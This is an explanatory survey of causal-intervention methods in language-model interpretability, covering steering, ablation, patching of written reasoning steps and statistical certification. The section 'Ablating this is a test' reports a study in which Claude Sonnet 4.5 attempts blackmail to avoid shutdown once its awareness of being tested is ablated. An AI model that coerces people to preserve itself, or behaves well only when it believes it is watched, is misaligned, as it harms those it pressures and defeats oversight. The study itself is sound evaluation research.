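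Some researchers measure the steering strength needed to change an answer. In *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness*, Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues (2026) steered along the lens vector of the word that came top most often in the last ten layers. They raised the strength in steps of 1% of the activation's length, in both directions, until the meaning of the answer changed. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, Llama 3.1 8B changed its right answers at an average strength of 0.15 and its wrong ones at 0.05. Across three models and five datasets, this margin separated right from wrong answers with scores of 0.56 to 0.75. Because any change of answer counts, the margin measures how easily steering changes an answer, whether or not the steered word has anything to do with the change. A sweep along random directions would help show whether the word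 matters.

Held-out prompts test whether the chosen components matter beyond the prompts used to find them. Mishra and colleagues applied the four-head knockout to ten families they had not used to select the heads. The mean recovery was 2.177, but the effect was reliable only in the five families with an irrelevant quantity in a different unit. The other five expressed the same quantity in different units, and recovery was below 0.35 in four of them. All ten differ in type from the 20 families used for selection. The benchmark's other 33 sensitive families of the original type would have been a more direct test.

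The researchers checked for damage by measuring accuracy on 40 other families, and the knockout changed it from 70.0% to 71.3%. The knockout therefore doesn't damage the model's ability to do physics, though this check wouldn't detect a loss of ability at other tasks. The result also shows that a large change in S can leave accuracy almost unchanged.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* measures both the loss of a specific ability and the general damage caused by removing attention heads. Gurnee and colleagues inserted a word's lens vector into the user's message and asked the model whether it noticed an implanted thought. They then removed the 1% of attention heads that were best at carrying lens vectors between tokens. This reduced the rate at which the model reported the inserted word from 54% to 9%, while removing random heads from the same layers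 did not reduce it. On ordinary text, removing the selected heads changed the top prediction for the next token at 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads.

Clamping a quantity inside the network during an intervention tests whether the intervention's effect passes through that quantity. Gurnee and colleagues did this with the lens coordinates in their two-hop questions. In the physics study, clamping the probe's direction during the knockout would show whether head 11 acts through that direction.

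The same procedure found no reliable effect in two other models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the mean recovery was 1.748, close to Qwen's figure, but its 95% interval ran from −3.5 to 6.7. Recovery is calculated by dividing by S, so it becomes erratic when S is small. If S is 0.05 nats and an intervention shifts it by 0.5, the recovery is 10 or −10. In a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the recovery was 0.086. Mishra and colleagues later tested 32 heads in each of three Llama layers and found one with a recovery of 1.847, but they base no claim on these runs because the records were incomplete. That head, the best of 96, would also need testing on new prompts.

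### When the random control wins

Song, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer*, set out in advance what their controls should show. They looked for sparse autoencoder features that were active when a model solved a maths problem in English but not when it failed the same problem in another language. They call a set of features sufficient if activating it improves reasoning in the other language, necessary if suppressing it harms reasoning in English, and specific if random features do not have the same effects. These are the accuracies, in per cent, of Gemma 2 9B on 311 problems:

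| | Thai | Korean | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 48.2 | 49.2 | 48.2 |
| Selected features | 49.2 | 52.4 | 51.8 |
| The same number of random features | 47.8 | 46.8 | 52.3 |

For Korean, the selected features helped and the random ones did harm. For Vietnamese, the random features helped slightly more than the selected ones, so the improvement is not specific by the researchers' own definition. Without the random-feature control, Vietnamese would have looked like one of the two clear successes. The Thai result is also weak, since 1.4 percentage points on 311 problems is about four problems.

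Suppressing the Vietnamese set in English did pass the control. It lowered accuracy from 56.9% to 52.1%, while suppressing random features lowered it to 55.5%. The features may therefore matter for reasoning in English even though activating them in Vietnamese is no better than activating other features.

### An answer named in advance

Many interventions can stop a model from giving its usual answer, but few can make it give a particular different one. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) uses the second, stricter requirement to test whether a model's final answer depends on the intermediate steps it writes down.

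Their prompts list facts about invented words and ask a question that takes two to six steps. Suppose the facts are that Blick's friend is Dorvan, Dorvan's owner is Mell and Tasp's owner is Quen. Asked for the owner of Blick's friend, the model writes "Dorvan" as step 1 and then answers "Mell". The researchers also run a prompt in which Blick's friend is Tasp and save the activations where the model writes "Tasp". They patch these into the original run where the model wrote "Dorvan". If the model uses the written step, its answer should become "Quen". They count only this change as a success and any other change as disruption, a criterion they call flip-to-target.

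In Qwen3-4B, 76.9% of 851 patches at layer 8 produced the named answer. Several controls give this number a scale:

- Patching the same activations into a random other position produced the named answer in 11.3% of cases. This is high for an invented word, presumably because later tokens could still read the new word from the wrong place.
- Patching the underlying fact in the prompt did so in 83% of cases, which serves as a ceiling for the method.
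- Patching after the model had given its answer never changed it.
- Patching in a word from a different problem made the model answer with that word in 1 to 15% of cases.

The usual test edits the model's written reasoning. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane replaced "Dorvan" with "Tasp" in that reasoning and let the model continue, and the answer changed to the named one in 88.2% of cases. On matched items, this rate was 11.4 percentage points higher than with patching. The gap was 20.2 points on two-step problems and 6.6 points on six-step problems. They conclude that text editing overstates how much the answer depends on the stated steps, especially on easy problems.

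Nearly half of the gap could come from the limits of patching, because text editing also beats the 83% ceiling, which the researchers measured by patching the fact itself. A patch at layer 8 leaves the original word in place in the layers below, where it can still affect later tokens. The researchers also had to truncate some patches when the two words had different numbers of tokens. Both problems would lower the patching score even for a model that relied on every step.

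The smaller Qwen3-1.7B gives better evidence of reasoning that the model does not use. Its score fell from 68.4% on two-step problems to 29.7% on six-step problems, while the score for text editing stayed 9 to 19 points higher. The test requires a correct answer in the right format, which left 120 of the 250 runs usable, so these figures cover only the problems the model could solve.

### Ablating "this is a test"

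The evaluation-awareness experiment by Gurnee and colleagues records sampled behaviour. In its scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 is an assistant with access to a company's email. It learns that an executive plans to shut it down that day and is having an affair. Before the model writes anything, the lens shows words such as "leverage" and "blackmail", but also "fake" and "fictional".

The researchers collected 28 words and word fragments that clearly described the scenario as artificial, including "simulation", "mock" and "benchmark". They removed the lens directions of these words at every token position in the layers where the lens is readable. They then sampled 30 replies to each of six versions of the scenario, with and without the ablation.

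| | Unmodified | Ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that state the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Replies that attempt blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

All 13 blackmail attempts came from the ablated group, which would happen by chance about 1 time in 10,000 if the ablation made no difference. The model still refused in most ablated replies, often saying that blackmail is wrong whatever its situation. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model behaves well partly because it is aware of being tested.

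Nanda is more hesitant about the result. Once a model has written that a scenario is a test, it will probably act as if it were being tested. The ablation may work mainly by keeping such remarks out of the reasoning, in which case it is weak evidence of what the model had recognised before it began to write. Nanda still expects some real effect, because the unmodified model never attempted blackmail, even in the roughly 52 of 180 replies that did not mention a test. If the true rate in those replies were the 7% seen under ablation, the chance of no attempts in 52 would be about 2%. But these replies were not a random sample, since the model may have left out the remark when it was sure of refusing for other reasons.

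A direct control would leave the activations alone and forbid the 28 tokens in the output. If blackmail rises to about 7% under the ban, the missing words can explain the result. If blackmail stays at zero, the ablation must have changed something besides the words. The model could still express awareness in other words, such as by writing that the emails look "staged", so the comparison is fair only if stated awareness also falls to about 3%. Researchers could also ablate only while the model reads the prompt, so that it can still use the words in its reply.

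Another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues suggests a version of the control based on layer depth. They gave the model sentences that implied a concept, such as France, without naming it, and asked it to name either that concept or a different one of the same kind. Removing the concept's lens vector in late layers made the model less likely to say "France" in both tasks. Removing it in earlier layers hardly affected naming, but made the model about five times as likely to say "France" when asked for a different country. Removing an equal amount of another concept of the same kind had a much smaller effect. An ablation confined to the earlier layers should therefore interfere less with saying the words. If it still increased blackmail, Nanda's explanation would be much less likely.

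The blackmail comparison also needs a control for general damage, such as removing 28 unrelated word directions. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to reflect on ethical principles when interrupted, and its dishonesty score in reports about fabricated software bugs fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the lens vectors of 176 words related to ethics raised the score to 0.22. As a control, they applied the same ablation to the untrained model, and its score stayed at 0.25. On a second test, ablating 63 such vectors raised the trained model's score from 0.05 to 0.23, but it also raised the untrained model's score from 0.38 to 0.48, so more than half of the trained model's increase could be a general effect of the ablation.

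### Which interventions a score averages over

A success rate of 90% depends on which inputs and which interventions the researcher sampled. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes stating both before estimating anything. Let D be the distribution of inputs, Π the distribution of interventions, and Y a score between 0 and 1 for one input and one intervention. The quantity to report is

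θ = average of Y(x, i) over inputs x from D and interventions i from Π.

Changing Π can change the result substantially. Asiaee took a network that recognises handwritten digits and made a smaller version that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. He then replaced some of those units' values with their values on another image, in both networks, and checked whether the two still gave the same digit. When each unit had a 10% chance of being replaced, the networks agreed in 99.0% of cases. At 50%, they agreed in 68.9%. Both figures are correct, but either one alone could mislead a reader about how well the small network stands in for the large one.

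The second part of the method deals with repeated looks at the data. An ordinary 95% confidence interval assumes that the researcher fixed the number of runs in advance. Someone who checks after every 100 runs and stops when the result looks good gets many chances to be misled, and the overall error rate rises above 5%. Asiaee uses confidence sequences instead. These are intervals C₁, C₂, C₃ and so on, one after each run, with the guarantee that

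P(θ is in Cₙ for every n) ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ is the accepted error rate, such as 0.05. The simplest version divides δ among all possible stopping points, giving the nth look δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²). These shares add up to δ because the sum of 1/n² is π²/6. The interval after n runs is the mean score plus or minus

√(ln(2/δₙ) / 2n).

After 2,000 runs with δ = 0.05, the interval is ±0.070. If the number of runs were fixed in advance, it would be ±0.030, so being able to check the results at any time more than doubles the width.

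A version based on betting usually gives a much narrower interval. For each candidate value m of θ, a hypothetical gambler starts with 1 unit and bets that the scores will average something other than m. If m is the true value, the game is fair, and the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The method rules out every m for which the money reaches 20 units. Suppose m is 0.5 and each run multiplies the money by 1 + 0.5(Y − 0.5), where Y is the run's score. If every score is 1, the money grows by a factor of 1.25 per run and passes 20 units after 14 runs. On the name task in GPT-2 small, showing that a 13-head circuit recovers at least 90% of the clean behaviour took 102 runs with betting and 1,875 with the simple version.

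Researchers can also oversample interventions they expect to fail, then reweight the scores to avoid biasing the result. Suppose one kind of intervention makes up 1% of Π, and the researcher picks it deliberately in 30% of runs and samples from Π in the rest. It then appears in 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 30.7% of runs. Multiplying its scores by 0.01/0.307, and all other scores by 1/0.7, corrects the average. In the digit experiment, oversampling was better at finding failures than at confirming a high score, where it roughly doubled the number of runs needed.

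The guarantee covers only the estimate, and Asiaee notes that it doesn't show whether the score captures the mechanism the researcher cares about. The score must also stay between 0 and 1, so he clips the recovery to that range. A recovery of 1.848 would count as 1, and the method could certify an intervention that reversed the effect as almost perfect.

Stating D can also narrow a claim. For the evaluation-awareness ablation, D consists of six versions of one scenario. There were 13 blackmail attempts in 180 replies, which puts the blackmail rate between about 4% and 12% for those six prompts. Estimating the rate for other tests would require a sample of those tests.
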